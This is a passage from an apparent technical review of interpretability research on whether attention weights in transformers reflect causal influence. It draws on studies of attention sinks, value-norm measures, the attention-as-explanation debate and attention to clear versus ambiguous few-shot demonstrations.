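How much attention a sink takes also depends on how the text begins. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, counted the heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. In Mistral-7B, 98 percent of heads did so when the text began with the usual start-of-text marker, but only 3 percent did without it. In Llama-3.2-3B the figures were 99 and 92 percent. Two studies of Mistral could therefore find very different raw attention shares for the same query if only one included the marker. Sinks can also form far from the start of the text, as *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports for the middle layers of several Qwen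 models. If one of these falls inside a demonstration, it raises the demonstrations' share of attention without adding much information.

### Measures that include the values

An obvious remedy is to measure the whole product. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed replacing the weight a_j with the length of the vector that token j adds to the head's output:

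‖a_j W_O v_j‖

They applied it to BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in missing words. Previous work had found that BERT's heads attend heavily to the separator tokens between passages, but that changing these weights made little difference to its predictions. The new measure showed that the separators' vectors were so short that they contributed little despite the high attention weights. Attention weight and vector length were negatively correlated for separators (−0.69), less so for commas and full stops (−0.25), and almost uncorrelated for other tokens (−0.06).

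The correction may be smaller for ordinary words. In BERT, the length of the transformed vectors typically varied by about 22 percent around a head's average, so two words with equal weights usually had contributions of similar length. But *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) notes that tokens with little attention can have very long value vectors. For example, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 gives a contribution twice as long as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

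Whole heads can also have little effect. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways to find heads that do nothing on a given input. They set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and tested 14 language models on MMLU. On average, they could remove more than 12 percent of heads and keep accuracy within one percent of the original. For most models, the best criterion was the average length of a head's output relative to that of other heads in its layer. Selecting heads by their attention to the first token missed some inactive heads, because a head can also spread its attention over several tokens with short value vectors.

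A contribution's length still leaves out its direction. A long vector at right angles to the direction that favours "took" adds nothing to the score of "took", and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Length is also never negative, so it cannot distinguish a token that helps the right answer from one that hurts it. Researchers can account for direction by projecting each contribution onto the direction that raises the answer's score, which gives figures like the 0.60 and 0.45 above. The projection measures only a head's direct effect on the output, so it would miss most of the effect of the two heads in Qwen3-4B that worked by changing where later heads attend.

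### Mixing between tokens

Attention weights and values belong to positions, and a position's vector soon holds information about more than its own token. In the first layer, the vector at "take" contains little besides that word. Each layer adds information from other positions, and after ten or twenty layers the vector may also hold the past-tense rule from the demonstrations. A head that attends to "take" in a late layer could be copying the rule, the verb or both.

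In a few-shot prompt, information passes only from the demonstrations to the query, because the query comes later and each token in a typical language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector at "take" can therefore contain a lot about the demonstrations, so attention to the query may overstate how much a head relies on the query itself. It can also understate this reliance. If an early head has already copied "take" to the final colon, later heads can use the verb without attending to it again, and the query's share of attention in those layers could fall to zero without any loss of accuracy.

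To test how far information spreads, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and compared the vectors at other positions. In Gemma 7B, the change spread much further when they removed the first-token marker, and the attention maps became smoother. They conclude that sinks slow mixing, since a head that attends to the sink brings in little from other tokens. The result fits their account, although removing a marker that the model normally relies on may also disturb it in other ways.

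### The debate over attention as explanation

Mixing was central to a debate that began in 2019, when many researchers presented attention weights as explanations of a model's decisions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice. In most of the paper's models, a recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors, and a final layer made the prediction.

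The first experiment compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word, and the change in the prediction after deleting the word. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Replacing the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately raised the correlation to about 0.65.

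Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often had little effect on the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction almost the same. In one negative review, the model had attended to the word "waste", but it made the same prediction when its attention was moved to "was". They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction, so showing a reader either set of weights as the explanation would be misleading.

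The two-group identity suggests why the shuffling made so little difference. If the recurrent network has spread the information that a review is negative over all the review's word vectors, the attention layer averages vectors that all favour the same prediction. The means of any two groups are then nearly equal, as in the second row of the table, and moving attention between them barely changes the output. This explanation also fits an exception, a model that had to decide whether a hospital record indicated diabetes. A few words settled the positive cases, and changing the attention did change those predictions.

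In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked the narrower question of whether attention correctly ranks the vectors that go into the attention layer. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and checked whether the model's decision changed. On each of four datasets, removing the vector with the highest weight left the decision unchanged in more than four fifths of the test documents, though it usually had more effect than removing a random one. They then removed vectors one after another until the decision changed. This often took fewer removals when they ranked the vectors by gradient than when they ranked them by attention, so in those cases the vectors with the most attention were not the smallest set that the decision depended on. In models without an encoder to mix information between words, decisions changed after far fewer removals, and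 ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradient.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had separated the attention weights from the model that computes them. Weights found by a separate search for each text might not be ones that any trained model would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one, and proposed four tests.

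First, they forced the attention to be uniform. On two news datasets the models did almost as well as before (on one, F1 was 0.960 instead of 0.964, where 1 is perfect). Such tasks cannot show whether attention explains anything, because the models hardly need it. Second, they retrained the models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies between runs. For diabetes it varied a lot in negative cases, which makes the alternative weights there less surprising.

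Their third test put the recurrent model's attention weights into a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with those weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with uniform weights, so the recurrent model's weights carried information about which words matter. In the fourth test, they successfully trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention and almost no loss of accuracy. But when they gave the simple network weights from such a model, its score on film reviews fell to 0.700.

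Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish between a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, and a faithful one, which describes what the model did. Their results support using attention as a source of plausible explanations and as a rough guide to useful words. They also confirm that a model can make the same predictions with very different attention. Their reply therefore gives little support to a claim that accuracy falls because the query's share of attention falls, since that would have to be a faithful explanation.

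### From classifiers to language models

These experiments tested classifiers, so their results may not hold for a language model with a few-shot prompt. The classifiers had one attention layer (two in some of Serrano and Smith's models), and the output of attention went almost directly into the prediction. A language model has hundreds of heads and a residual stream that carries information past each of them, so one head's weights probably determine less of the output than a classifier's attention weights did.

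Other differences suggest the opposite. A film review contains many words that indicate its sentiment, whereas "take" is the only token in the prompt that identifies the verb to change. In this respect the query resembles the few decisive words in the diabetes records, where attention did matter. The number of possible outputs also differs. Serrano and Smith warn that their test, which checks whether the model's decision changes, may not suit language modelling, where almost any intervention might change the top choice among tens of thousands of tokens. Dangal and Shakya (2026) make a similar point about how far the early debate applies in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They tested language models directly by shifting attention towards words such as prepositions.

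### Compensation

A model with many heads can also compensate for a change in one of them. Suppose a researcher blocks one head's attention to "take", which would by itself lower the score of "took" by 0.55. If a later head responds by adding 0.45 more than usual, the score falls by only 0.10. The experiment then makes the first head's use of the query look negligible, even though the head did use it in the unmodified model.

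A token that gets much attention can have little effect because of redundant heads, backup heads or normalisation. Most language models rescale the residual stream before each layer, so when one contribution disappears, the remaining ones can become relatively larger. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out that a head's importance then depends on which other heads are intact.

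Unlike the other causes, compensation can hide a real contribution. A researcher can find short values, cancelling directions and sinks by examining one normal run of the model. To detect compensation, the researcher has to compare the later layers before and after the intervention, or change several heads at once.

### A case from number theory

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, compared attention with causal influence in a model small enough to study in detail, with two layers of four heads each. The model classifies elliptic curves, which are a type of cubic equation. Its input for each curve is a list of 128 numbers, and those at prime positions p give the number of solutions the equation has modulo p. It predicts whether the curve's rank, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, is 0 or 1, with about 99 percent accuracy.

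Konda measured causal influence by patching one position at a time from a run on a curve of rank 0 into a run on a curve of rank 1, and recording how much of the gap between the two outputs each patch closed. The table shows averages over 200 pairs of curves, next to the attention in one first-layer head.

| Position | Patching effect | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | under 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
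| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 11 | under 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but received less than 1 percent of this head's attention. Position 11 received ten times as much attention but was not among the ten positions with the largest effects. Position 13 received a lot of attention and also had a large effect.

Konda presents this as an instance of what Jain and Wallace found. But the comparison is incomplete because it includes attention from only one of the model's eight heads. Another head may attend more to position 31, or the value there may be unusually large. All the effects are also small. Position 31 closes 3.4 percent of the gap, and the ten strongest positions would together close about 20 percent if their effects added up.

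Attention was more informative about the general pattern. Konda trained 50 of these models, and 198 of their 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime positions than to the others. This makes sense because the numbers at prime positions determine all the rest. But three of the ten positions with the largest patching effects (9, 25 and 26) were not prime.

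## When some demonstrations are ambiguous, does attention to the clear ones matter?

Attention can move from an ambiguous demonstration, such as "let: let", to a clear one that fits only the intended rule, such as "make: made", without changing the query's share. If accuracy depends on how much attention the clear demonstrations receive, a model could fail on a long prompt because it attended to the ambiguous ones instead, regardless of the query's share.

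### Accuracy with ambiguous and clear demonstrations

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the problem with countries and cities. "Japan: Tokyo" and "France: Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", two rules that give different answers for the United States. "Australia: Sydney" and "Turkey: Istanbul" rule out "name the capital".

They measured the effect of ambiguity on two Qwen3 models, which were asked to name the sport associated with a country. The link between country and sport had several plausible explanations in one pool of ten demonstrations, while the other pool used distinctive national sports. Each prompt drew all its demonstrations from one pool, and the test questions came from the same list in both conditions. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

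| Model | Demonstrations | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Ambiguous | 12.2 | 15.1 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Clear | 17.6 | 41.0 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | Ambiguous | 26.5 | 26.7 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Clear | 42.1 | 54.2 | 60.2 |

Adding demonstrations helped a lot when they were clear and very little when they were ambiguous. Both conditions used the same prompt format and shot counts, so with equal logits the query's share of attention would have fallen about equally. That fall therefore cannot explain why accuracy rose much more with clear demonstrations. But the pools contained different countries and sports, so the clear demonstrations may also have helped in other ways, for example by being more like the test answers.

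In a second task, where the models had to name a person associated with a company, the advantage of clear demonstrations stayed between 17 and 23 points at every shot count instead of growing. The larger model also did worse with eight demonstrations than with four, falling from 93.1 to 84.5 percent when they were clear and from 70.8 to 64.8 percent when they were ambiguous. The smaller model improved in both cases.

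Tong and colleagues also built an arithmetic task in which they could calculate exactly how much each demonstration reveals. A model sees pairs of numbers with a result and has to work out whether the rule is addition, subtraction or multiplication, all modulo 17. The input (0, 0) gives 0 under all three rules, so it is ambiguous. For the clear demonstrations, they used only inputs for which the rules give three different results. When addition is the true rule, the evidence that a demonstration (x, y) provides against another rule is

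log [ p(y | x, addition) / p(y | x, other rule) ]

This is always zero for an ambiguous demonstration. For a clear one it averages 5.41, which corresponds to multiplying the odds in favour of addition by about 220. (It would be infinite if 5 percent of the results were not random errors.)

The error of small transformers trained on this task depended mainly on the number of clear demonstrations. With an average of eight clear demonstrations, the error was 13 percent when the prompt had 32 demonstrations in total and 11 percent when it had 16. With an average of sixteen, it was 4.8 percent with 64 demonstrations in total and 2.9 percent with 32. Some of the remaining difference arises because the number of clear demonstrations varies more by chance from prompt to prompt when they are rarer.

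### How demonstrations inform one another

A model that reads "let: let" and "make: made" separately gets conflicting information about the rule. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) investigated how gemma-2-2b resolves such conflicts. They first traced the flow of information in five unambiguous tasks: copying, capitalisation, past tense, countries and their capitals, and athletes and their sports.

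Bakalova and colleagues cut the connection from one position to a later one by replacing the keys and values the later position receives from the earlier one with those from a prompt of random words. They do this in every layer at once and leave the model's other connections intact. They can then cut all but a few connections and measure how much accuracy remains.

They started with the simplest circuit that could do the task. Each demonstration's output can attend to its own input, and the last position can attend to the query and all the outputs, so no demonstration receives information from another. With ten demonstrations, this circuit reached 93 percent on past tense, close to the whole model's 99 percent. But it reached only 55 percent on capitalisation and 41 percent on capitals, where the whole model scored 99 and 88 percent.

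Restoring some of the connections between demonstrations (from inputs to later inputs and from outputs to later outputs) recovered at least 90 percent of the whole model's accuracy on every task. Bakalova and colleagues conclude that the model works in two stages. The first is contextualization, in which each demonstration takes in information from earlier ones, mostly in the lower half of the layers. The second is aggregation, in which the last position collects the results, mostly in the middle and upper layers. Many of the heads that do this are function-vector heads.

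Bakalova and colleagues tested what information these connections carry by replacing it with information from other prompts. When the last position received activations from different but valid demonstrations of the same task, accuracy hardly changed. When it received activations from mismatched pairs, such as "France: London", the model failed on four of the five tasks. The exception was the task with athletes and sports, where any athlete paired with any sport was enough. On the other four tasks, the last position therefore uses the rule that a demonstration conveys and makes little use of its particular words. The connections between demonstrations mainly carry the type of input or output, for example that the outputs are cities, and sometimes the rule itself.

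Bakalova and colleagues also altered the attention weights by replacing the keys at the outputs, or the query vectors at the last position, with those from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy changed by at most four points on any task. This small effect would make sense if every demonstration conveyed the same rule, because the values would then be similar and moving attention between them would change little.

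Ambiguous demonstrations remove that similarity. Bakalova and colleagues replaced some of the past-tense demonstrations with verbs such as "put" and "spread", which have the same form in both tenses. The table compares these prompts with shorter ones that contain the same number of clear demonstrations and no ambiguous ones. Accuracy is in percent, and each figure comes from 100 test prompts.

| Clear | Ambiguous | Whole model | Simplest circuit |
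|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62 | 27 |
| 1 | 2 | 66 | 34 |
| 3 | 0 | 96 | 84 |
| 3 | 7 | 95 | 56 |
| 5 | 0 | 93 | 70 |
| 5 | 5 | 98 | 80 |
| 7 | 0 | 96 | 88 |
| 7 | 3 | 98 | 95 |

In the whole model, adding seven ambiguous demonstrations to three clear ones changed accuracy by one point, well within the margin of error. If all attention logits were equal, the same addition would cut the query's share of attention from 25 to 9 percent. The small change in accuracy is evidence against a large effect of dilution at these lengths, though only for an easy task with very short queries.

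The simplest circuit was less robust. Its accuracy fell from 84 to 56 percent when seven ambiguous demonstrations were added to three clear ones, and most of its errors were copies. Adding connections between neighbouring demonstrations raised accuracy to 68 percent, and a larger set that included connections through the separators raised it to 90 percent. The model therefore needs contextualization to handle this conflict, even though it can do the ordinary past-tense task almost as well without it.

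Bakalova and colleagues considered two ways contextualization could help. Ambiguous demonstrations might take in the rule from clear ones, so that "let: let" comes to convey the past tense. Or clear demonstrations might take in information about the ambiguous ones and change in a way that overrides them. To test this, they replaced the keys and values that the last position received from one kind of demonstration with those from prompts containing only clear or only ambiguous demonstrations. The circuit's accuracy without replacement was 90 percent.

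| Replaced at | Replacements from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous demonstrations | All-ambiguous prompts | 90% |
| Ambiguous demonstrations | All-clear prompts | 94% |
| Clear demonstrations | All-ambiguous prompts | 2% |
| Clear demonstrations | All-clear prompts | 46% |

The ambiguous demonstrations evidently did not need information about the rule from the clear ones, since accuracy stayed at 90 percent when they came from prompts that did not indicate the rule. The 46 percent accuracy after replacing the clear demonstrations is more surprising, because the replacements were valid past-tense demonstrations from prompts with nothing to override. The model must therefore process clear demonstrations differently when ambiguous ones surround them. Because Bakalova and colleagues replaced keys and values together, this difference could have affected how much attention the clear demonstrations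 received, what information they supplied, or both.

### Attention to the clear demonstrations

Wang and colleagues, including Bakalova, separated these possibilities. They tested three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion. Five of their tasks used only clear demonstrations: capitals, athletes' sports, the countries of national parks, past tense, and English to French. The other five mixed clear and ambiguous ones.

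| Task | Ambiguous demonstration | Clear demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | let: let | make: made |
| Simplified to traditional Chinese | 堂: 堂 | 卫: 衛 |
| English to Japanese | university: 大学 | onion: 玉ねぎ |
| English to French | menu: menu | soldier: soldat |
| Capitalisation | Jupiter: Jupiter | indigo: Indigo |

The Japanese word for "university" is also correct in Chinese, so that demonstration doesn't settle which language to translate into. The prompts had 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations, with about two ambiguous ones for every clear one (3 to 2 with five demonstrations and 7 to 3 with ten). Wang and colleagues wanted enough ambiguity to create a conflict without making the task impossible. They also used two arrangements of each ambiguous prompt, because attention heads tend to attend more to recent demonstrations.

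Wang and colleagues compared the intact model with one in which no information could pass from a demonstration to the other demonstrations or to the query, while the last position could still attend to everything. In this isolated condition, any preference for clear demonstrations must come from the demonstrations themselves. They report the following average attention weights for the function-vector heads of gemma-2-2b on five-shot prompts. In the Chinese prompts, demonstrations 2 and 4 were clear.

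| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Traditional Chinese | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

On the capitals task, attention simply increased towards the end of the prompt. On the Chinese task, both clear demonstrations received more attention than any ambiguous one, including the most recent. Four of the other five models showed a similar preference on the Chinese task, but in one the clear demonstrations received 0.12 each and the ambiguous ones between 0.09 and 0.13.

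Wang and colleagues found through patching that the keys cause this preference, even when each demonstration is processed in isolation. They kept the query vector at the last position fixed and replaced the keys of the ambiguous demonstrations with keys from clear demonstrations in other prompts, matching token counts so that no position changed. The preference disappeared, leaving mostly a bias toward recent demonstrations. Replacing the clear demonstrations' keys with ambiguous ones had a similar effect.

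It is less certain that the keys encode clarity itself. In four of the five ambiguous tasks, the output repeats the input in ambiguous demonstrations and changes it in clear ones. Heads that attended more to changed words would therefore attend more to clear demonstrations, even if the keys did not encode clarity. The Japanese task is a partial check, because neither kind of demonstration repeats its input, and its results are mixed. Letting information pass between demonstrations concentrated attention much less there than on the other ambiguous tasks, but it did increase the clear demonstrations' contribution to the function vector relative to that of the ambiguous ones.

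On clear tasks with ten demonstrations, contextualization mostly evened out attention across the demonstrations. For capitals, the average position of the attention on demonstrations moved from 5.98 to 5.44, close to the 5.5 that an even spread would give. But on ambiguous tasks, contextualization concentrated attention on the clear demonstrations. These are the attention shares in gemma-2-2b for past tense at ten shots, calculated from the weights that Wang and colleagues report for each demonstration.

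| Attention on | Isolated | Intact |
|---|---|---|
| Three clear demonstrations | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Seven ambiguous demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Everything else | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The rise from 32 to 61 percent is measured as a share of all attention. As a share of the attention on demonstrations, the rise is from 37 to 64 percent. A clear demonstration received about 1.4 times as much attention as an ambiguous one in the isolated condition and about 4 times as much in the intact model. So most of the preference for clear demonstrations came from contextualization, although a weak preference existed without it.

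"Everything else" includes the query, the final separator and any sink, so the query received at most 5 percent of these heads' attention in the intact model. These heads could therefore hardly have been the model's main source of information about the query, and changes in the query's share of attention may matter more in other heads.

Wang and colleagues summarise how evenly attention is spread over n demonstrations with the normalised entropy,

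H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log n

where p_i is demonstration i's share of the attention on all demonstrations. H is 1 when the spread is even and 0 when a single demonstration gets everything. On past tense with ambiguous demonstrations, contextualization lowered H from 0.983 to 0.881 at ten shots. On Japanese it lowered H only from 0.992 to 0.976. On the clear tasks H stayed above 0.99.

The shift in attention also appears in the function vector. Wang and colleagues let the last position attend to only one demonstration and the query, and recorded the vector v_i that resulted. They then approximated the function vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum,

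v ≈ Σ w_i v_i

using the same weights w_i for all prompts in a batch. In gemma-2-2b, the approximation had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector, where 1 means the same direction. Injecting it also recovered most of the real vector's effect.

The weights for past tense at five shots, with demonstrations 2 and 4 clear, changed as follows.

| Demonstration | 1 | 2 (clear) | 3 | 4 (clear) | 5 |
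|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Intact | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

In the isolated condition, the last demonstration had the largest weight even though it was ambiguous. In the intact model, its weight was almost zero, and the two clear demonstrations dominated. These weights describe contributions to the function vector, so they are closer to causal influence than attention weights are. But they come from fitting a sum to observed vectors, and they don't show whether the shift toward the clear demonstrations improves the function vector.

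### Separating attention from content

To find out why contextualization improves function vectors, Wang and colleagues varied attention and content independently. They took the query and key vectors (routing) from either the isolated or the intact model, and the value vectors (content) from either one, which gave four combinations.

The outcome, F(routing, content), is injection accuracy, not accuracy on the original prompt. A higher F therefore means that the model has formed a better representation of the task, but not necessarily that it answers the original query correctly.

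Let 0 stand for isolated and 1 for intact. The total gain from contextualization is

G = F(1,1) − F(0,0)

The effect of routing can depend on which values the heads receive, so Wang and colleagues average it over both settings of content. They treat content in the same way. This is a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain between contributors:

φ_routing = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

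φ_content = ½[F(0,1) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(1,0)]

Suppose that injection accuracy is 30 percent with both factors isolated, 50 percent with only routing intact, 35 percent with only content intact, and 60 percent with both intact. Intact routing adds 20 points when content is isolated and 25 when it is intact, so φ_routing is the average, 22.5 points. Intact content adds 5 points when routing is isolated and 10 when it is intact, so φ_content is 7.5 points. The two values always sum to the total gain G, which is 30 points here, because the formula splits any interaction equally between them.

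Wang and colleagues count a factor as active if its φ is at least 0.05, which is five percentage points of injection accuracy. They apply this threshold to every combination of model, task, shot count and arrangement, giving 180 configurations for the ambiguous tasks and 90 for the clear ones.

| Active factors | Ambiguous tasks | Clear tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Routing only | 93 | 25 |
| Content only | 3 | 5 |
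| Both | 53 | 12 |
| Neither | 31 | 48 |
| Total | 180 | 90 |

Routing was active in 146 of the 180 ambiguous configurations. Content was active in 56, and in nearly all of those routing was active too. On clear tasks, all demonstrations convey the same rule, so a model gains little by choosing between them. Neither factor was active in 48 of the 90 clear configurations. This fits the earlier finding by Bakalova and colleagues that swapping keys or query vectors between prompts hardly changed accuracy on such tasks.

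The importance of content varied widely between models. Content was active in 22 of the 30 ambiguous configurations for gemma-2-9b, but in only 3 of 30 for gemma-2-27b and 1 of 30 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues count content as active only when contextualized values improve injection accuracy enough to meet the threshold. The 124 ambiguous configurations with inactive content therefore include some where contextualized values lowered accuracy, as well as those where they made no difference.

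These results help to explain why accuracy fell to 46 percent when Bakalova and colleagues replaced the clear demonstrations with ones from all-clear prompts. A clear demonstration in such a prompt has no ambiguous ones to contrast with, so its key may attract less attention when moved into a prompt that mixes the two. Wang and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in the function-vector head with the largest causal effect. The keys of clear and ambiguous demonstrations overlapped before contextualization but formed separate groups afterwards, with the clear ones closer to the query vectors. However, the two studies measured different outcomes, and neither tested whether restoring the keys alone would restore accuracy on the original prompt.

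The decomposition shows that a change in attention caused most of the improvement in the function vector on ambiguous tasks. It does not isolate the effect of attention to the clear demonstrations, because contextualized routing also changes the total attention on demonstrations, which rose from 0.86 to 0.95 in the past-tense example. Wang and colleagues examined the two changes separately by corrupting either the query or the demonstrations.

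### Why an ideal model would ignore ambiguous demonstrations

Wang and colleagues also prove that a simple model should attend less to ambiguous demonstrations. The model has to decide which of two rules, A or B, a prompt follows, and then apply it to the query. Each rule assigns +1 or −1 to every input in a finite set, and a demonstration is ambiguous if both rules give the output shown. A single attention head combines the demonstrations into one vector,

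r = Σ a_i ψ(x_i, y_i)

where ψ turns each demonstration into a vector and the weights a_i sum to one. A further function takes r and the query and predicts the answer. Training minimises the squared error plus two penalties, one on the length of the vectors and one on how sharply the prediction responds to changes in r.

The theorem shows that in every optimal solution that does better than chance, all clear demonstrations of rule A have the same vector, u_A, and all clear demonstrations of rule B have its opposite, −u_A. Opposite vectors are as far apart as their length allows, so they separate the two rules with the smallest penalty. Because the best prediction depends only on the rule and the query, r must also equal u_A for every rule-A prompt that contains at least one clear demonstration.

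A prompt whose only demonstration is ambiguous provides no evidence for either rule, so when the rules disagree on a query, the best prediction is halfway between theirs. The demonstration's vector therefore cannot be u_A. If the vector is zero and the demonstration is added to a prompt for rule A with an attention weight of 0.2, r shrinks from u_A to 0.8·u_A and the prediction moves towards the midpoint. To keep r at u_A, the ambiguous demonstration must have a weight of zero.

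Gemma-2-2b is far from this ideal, since it still gave the ambiguous past-tense demonstrations 0.34 of its attention. The theorem allows infinitely large differences between attention scores, which a real model cannot have. The theorem's model also doesn't pass information between demonstrations, so it can explain why a head would attend more to clear demonstrations in isolation, but not why contextualization strengthens this effect. The query receives no attention in this model. It reaches the prediction through a separate path, like the residual stream in a real transformer, so the optimal solution still uses the query fully.

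Both the theorem and the tasks assume that one rule answers every query and that every clear demonstration conveys it, so a demonstration's usefulness doesn't depend on the query. It does depend on the query when a model labels pleasant and unpleasant sentences "foo" and "bar", as in the experiments by Gao and Gao. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the query sentence with a class stored in the key at each label, and copy the labels that match. When Gao and Gao replaced one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class, the odds of the correct label fell by a factor of about 18. A different sentence from the same class changed the odds by only about 8 percent. Patching only the keys at the labels in nine upper layers reproduced about 80 percent of the effect of switching classes, measured on a logarithmic scale. In this task, a clear demonstration of "foo"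 should get attention when the query is pleasant and much less when it is unpleasant.

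## On ambiguous tasks, is it the total share or its distribution that tracks accuracy?

Letting the demonstrations exchange information raised both the total attention on demonstrations and the part of it that went to the clear ones. Either change could have improved the function vector. The difference matters because the claim about the query's share concerns the total, since any attention the demonstrations gain is taken from the query and the remaining tokens.

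Wang and colleagues ran an experiment in which the total share of attention and its distribution did not change together. They wanted to know whether the query or the demonstrations determine where function-vector heads attend. Yu and Ananiadou had suggested in 2024 that the query's identity is important, while the results of Bakalova and colleagues suggested that it is not the main influence.

### Corrupting one part of the prompt

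The experiment starts with an ambiguous prompt, such as ten past-tense demonstrations followed by "take". Wang and colleagues make two corrupted copies. In one they replace only the query, and in the other they replace every demonstration with one from an unrelated task, so "take" might follow a list of countries and their capitals. They run the intact model on a corrupted copy and record the query vectors its heads compute at the last position. Then they run the model on the original prompt and insert the recorded query vectors.

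The inserted vectors change how much attention each demonstration receives, but not the keys and values at the demonstrations, because the last position cannot influence earlier ones. Wang and colleagues then measure the attention of the function-vector heads and the injection accuracy of the resulting function vector.

A short calculation separates the two ways in which the patch can change a head's output. Let T be the total share of attention on demonstrations, p_i the fraction of T that goes to demonstration i, and u_i the mean value of that demonstration's tokens. The demonstrations contribute T·ū to the output, where ū = Σ p_i u_i. If the patch changes T to T′ and ū to ū′, their contribution changes by

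T′ū′ − Tū = (T′ − T)ū + T′(ū′ − ū)

The term with T′ − T is the effect of the total, and the term with ū′ − ū is the effect of the distribution. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) uses a similar formula to compare a head's output with and without demonstrations. It distinguishes between the information the head retrieves from the demonstrations and the attention they take away from other tokens.

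To see how much the two terms can differ, suppose that each unit of attention on clear demonstrations adds 1 to the evidence for the past-tense rule, and each unit on ambiguous ones, such as "let: let", subtracts 0.5 because they encourage copying. The top row of this table uses the intact model's attention shares on past tense. The other rows change either the total or the distribution.

| Attention | On clear | On ambiguous | Evidence for the rule |
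|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Total lower by a fifth | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Same total, proportions of the isolated model | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Reducing the total share of attention by a fifth removes a fifth of the evidence. Moving attention to the ambiguous demonstrations removes nearly all the evidence, even though the total stays at 0.95.

### Accuracy does not follow the total

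Wang and colleagues ran the experiment on all six models with 3, 5 and 10 demonstrations. On the ambiguous tasks, corrupting the query mainly reduced the total attention on demonstrations. Corrupting the demonstrations mainly moved attention from clear demonstrations to ambiguous ones, even where the total changed less. On most of these tasks, corrupting the demonstrations lowered injection accuracy much more than corrupting the query did.

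In the slides for a conference talk, Wang and colleagues give figures for one ambiguous task.

| Query vectors from | Injection accuracy | Attention on demonstrations | Attention elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 52% | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Prompt with corrupted query | 39% | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Prompt with corrupted demonstrations | 19% | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Injection accuracy did not depend only on the total attention to the demonstrations. That total was lowest with the corrupted query, yet accuracy was twice as high there as with the corrupted demonstrations. Even if the lower total caused the whole 13-point loss from corrupting the query, a proportional effect would explain only about 9 of the 33 points lost from corrupting the demonstrations. The shift of attention from clear to ambiguous demonstrations is the obvious candidate for the rest.

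The total and the distribution also vary separately between models. This table is based on the attention weights that Wang and colleagues report for the Chinese task with five demonstrations, when no information could pass between them. Two of the five demonstrations were clear, so they would receive 40 percent of the total if attention were spread evenly.

| Model | Total on demonstrations | Clear demonstrations' part of the total |
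|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b | 0.84 | 52% |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.86 | 47% |
| gemma-2-27b | 0.56 | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.83 | 54% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.70 | 53% |

Gemma-2-9b had the highest total share but a weaker preference for clear demonstrations than four of the other models. Llama-3.2-3B had the strongest preference, but 30 percent of its attention fell outside the demonstrations. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a similar mismatch between the amount of attention and its distribution in a comparison of two model designs. The design that put less attention on the first token also relied more heavily on the end of its context, so a smaller sink did not mean it used the text more evenly.

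### How injection accuracy treats the total

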